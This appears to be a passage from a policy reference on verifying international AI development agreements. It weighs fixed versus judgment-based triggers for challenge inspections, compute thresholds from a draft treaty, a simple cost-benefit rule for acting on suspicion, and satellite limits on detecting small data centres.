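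If every report ends in "low confidence", officials will learn to ignore the phrase. When the evidence can't distinguish between two explanations at all, analysts should say so instead of reporting 50% with low confidence, which looks like the result of an analysis.

### Linking a grade to an inspection

Governments could agree in advance that a given confidence grade automatically triggers a given action, or they could decide case by case. One possible action is a *challenge inspection*, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice at another party's request. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and lists challenge inspections in six of them. It covers only the technical mechanisms, not how an agreement should settle disputes or punish violations.

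The draft by Scher and colleagues uses both approaches. It sets fixed limits on training, banning anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also automatically requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing.

The draft relies on judgment for challenge inspections. Inspectors need "credible information" about dangerous activity and the consensus of the Executive Council. The host country must then let them in within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

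Speed is the best argument for fixed triggers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep acquiring chips, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's illustrative scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. Three months of argument about whether to inspect would use up a quarter of that time in the first case and more than half in the second. Gan doesn't discuss triggers, but any agreement whose members keep adding chips could face the same problem.

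Fixed triggers also make it harder to protect an ally or harass an enemy, and they needn't lead straight to an accusation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a scheme in which spacecraft would check satellites for nuclear warheads, and any satellite that failed would get a closer inspection. The false-alarm rate is set at one in a thousand, which would produce at most about ten false alarms across the whole constellation. The scheme would use other methods for 67 especially awkward targets, because they make up only 0.8% of the total but would take 16% of the effort to check the standard way. A fixed rule can handle most cases and leave the hard ones to judgment.

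The main argument against fixed triggers is that they put pressure on the analysts. If inspections start at 60% confidence, the difference between 58% and 62% becomes a diplomatic matter, although no analyst can measure a difference that small. A cheating developer can also try to stay just below the trigger.

Inspections also strain relations between states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. It recommends inspecting only the largest groups of chips, while protecting trade secrets. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't yet work. Avoiding inspections would therefore mean relying more on immature tests.

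People also disagree about which mistake is worse. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make, and they set modelDNA's thresholds accordingly. A government that fears a catastrophe from a secret training run might prefer ten needless inspections to one missed violation. A simple rule shows how much this matters. If an action costs C and would bring a benefit B when the suspicion is true, it is worth taking when the probability p satisfies

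p > C / B.

The burden of requesting training records might be a twentieth of the potential benefit, so a 5% suspicion would justify the request. An inspection whose burden is a quarter of its potential benefit would need a 25% suspicion, so no single confidence grade can be the right threshold for both.

The rule also leaves out how much an inspection would reveal. Suppose analysts assign a probability of 50% in two cases. In the first, they have low confidence, and inspecting the training logs would settle the question. In the second, they have already seen every relevant record. Only the first case is worth an inspection, so officials should read both the probability and the line about what would change the judgment.

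As a reasonable compromise, this reference suggests fixing the triggers for steps that are reversible and impose little burden, and leaving more burdensome steps to judgment. In the Heron case, the first version of the report would automatically oblige Country B to supply training records within a set time. The final version would put an inspection on the council's agenda, and the council would have to publish its reasons if it refused. Penalties would have to wait for a formal finding of breach.

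Severe actions need the most precise wording, but the draft treaty's wording is vague. "Credible information" can lead to an inspection, while "credible evidence" can justify sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues limit such attacks to necessary and proportionate measures, normally as a last resort. But two governments could still disagree about whether a 40% suspicion is credible, and one of them might act on it. The agreement should at least state a minimum probability for each kind of action and require a government that acts to explain how it reached its estimate.

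Even if the trigger for an inspection works perfectly, inspectors need to know where to go. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips, and may miss smaller ones. Larkfield rented 1,000 chips. Without the rental contract, the council could have been 75% sure that someone had made an undeclared training run without knowing where to send its inspectors.
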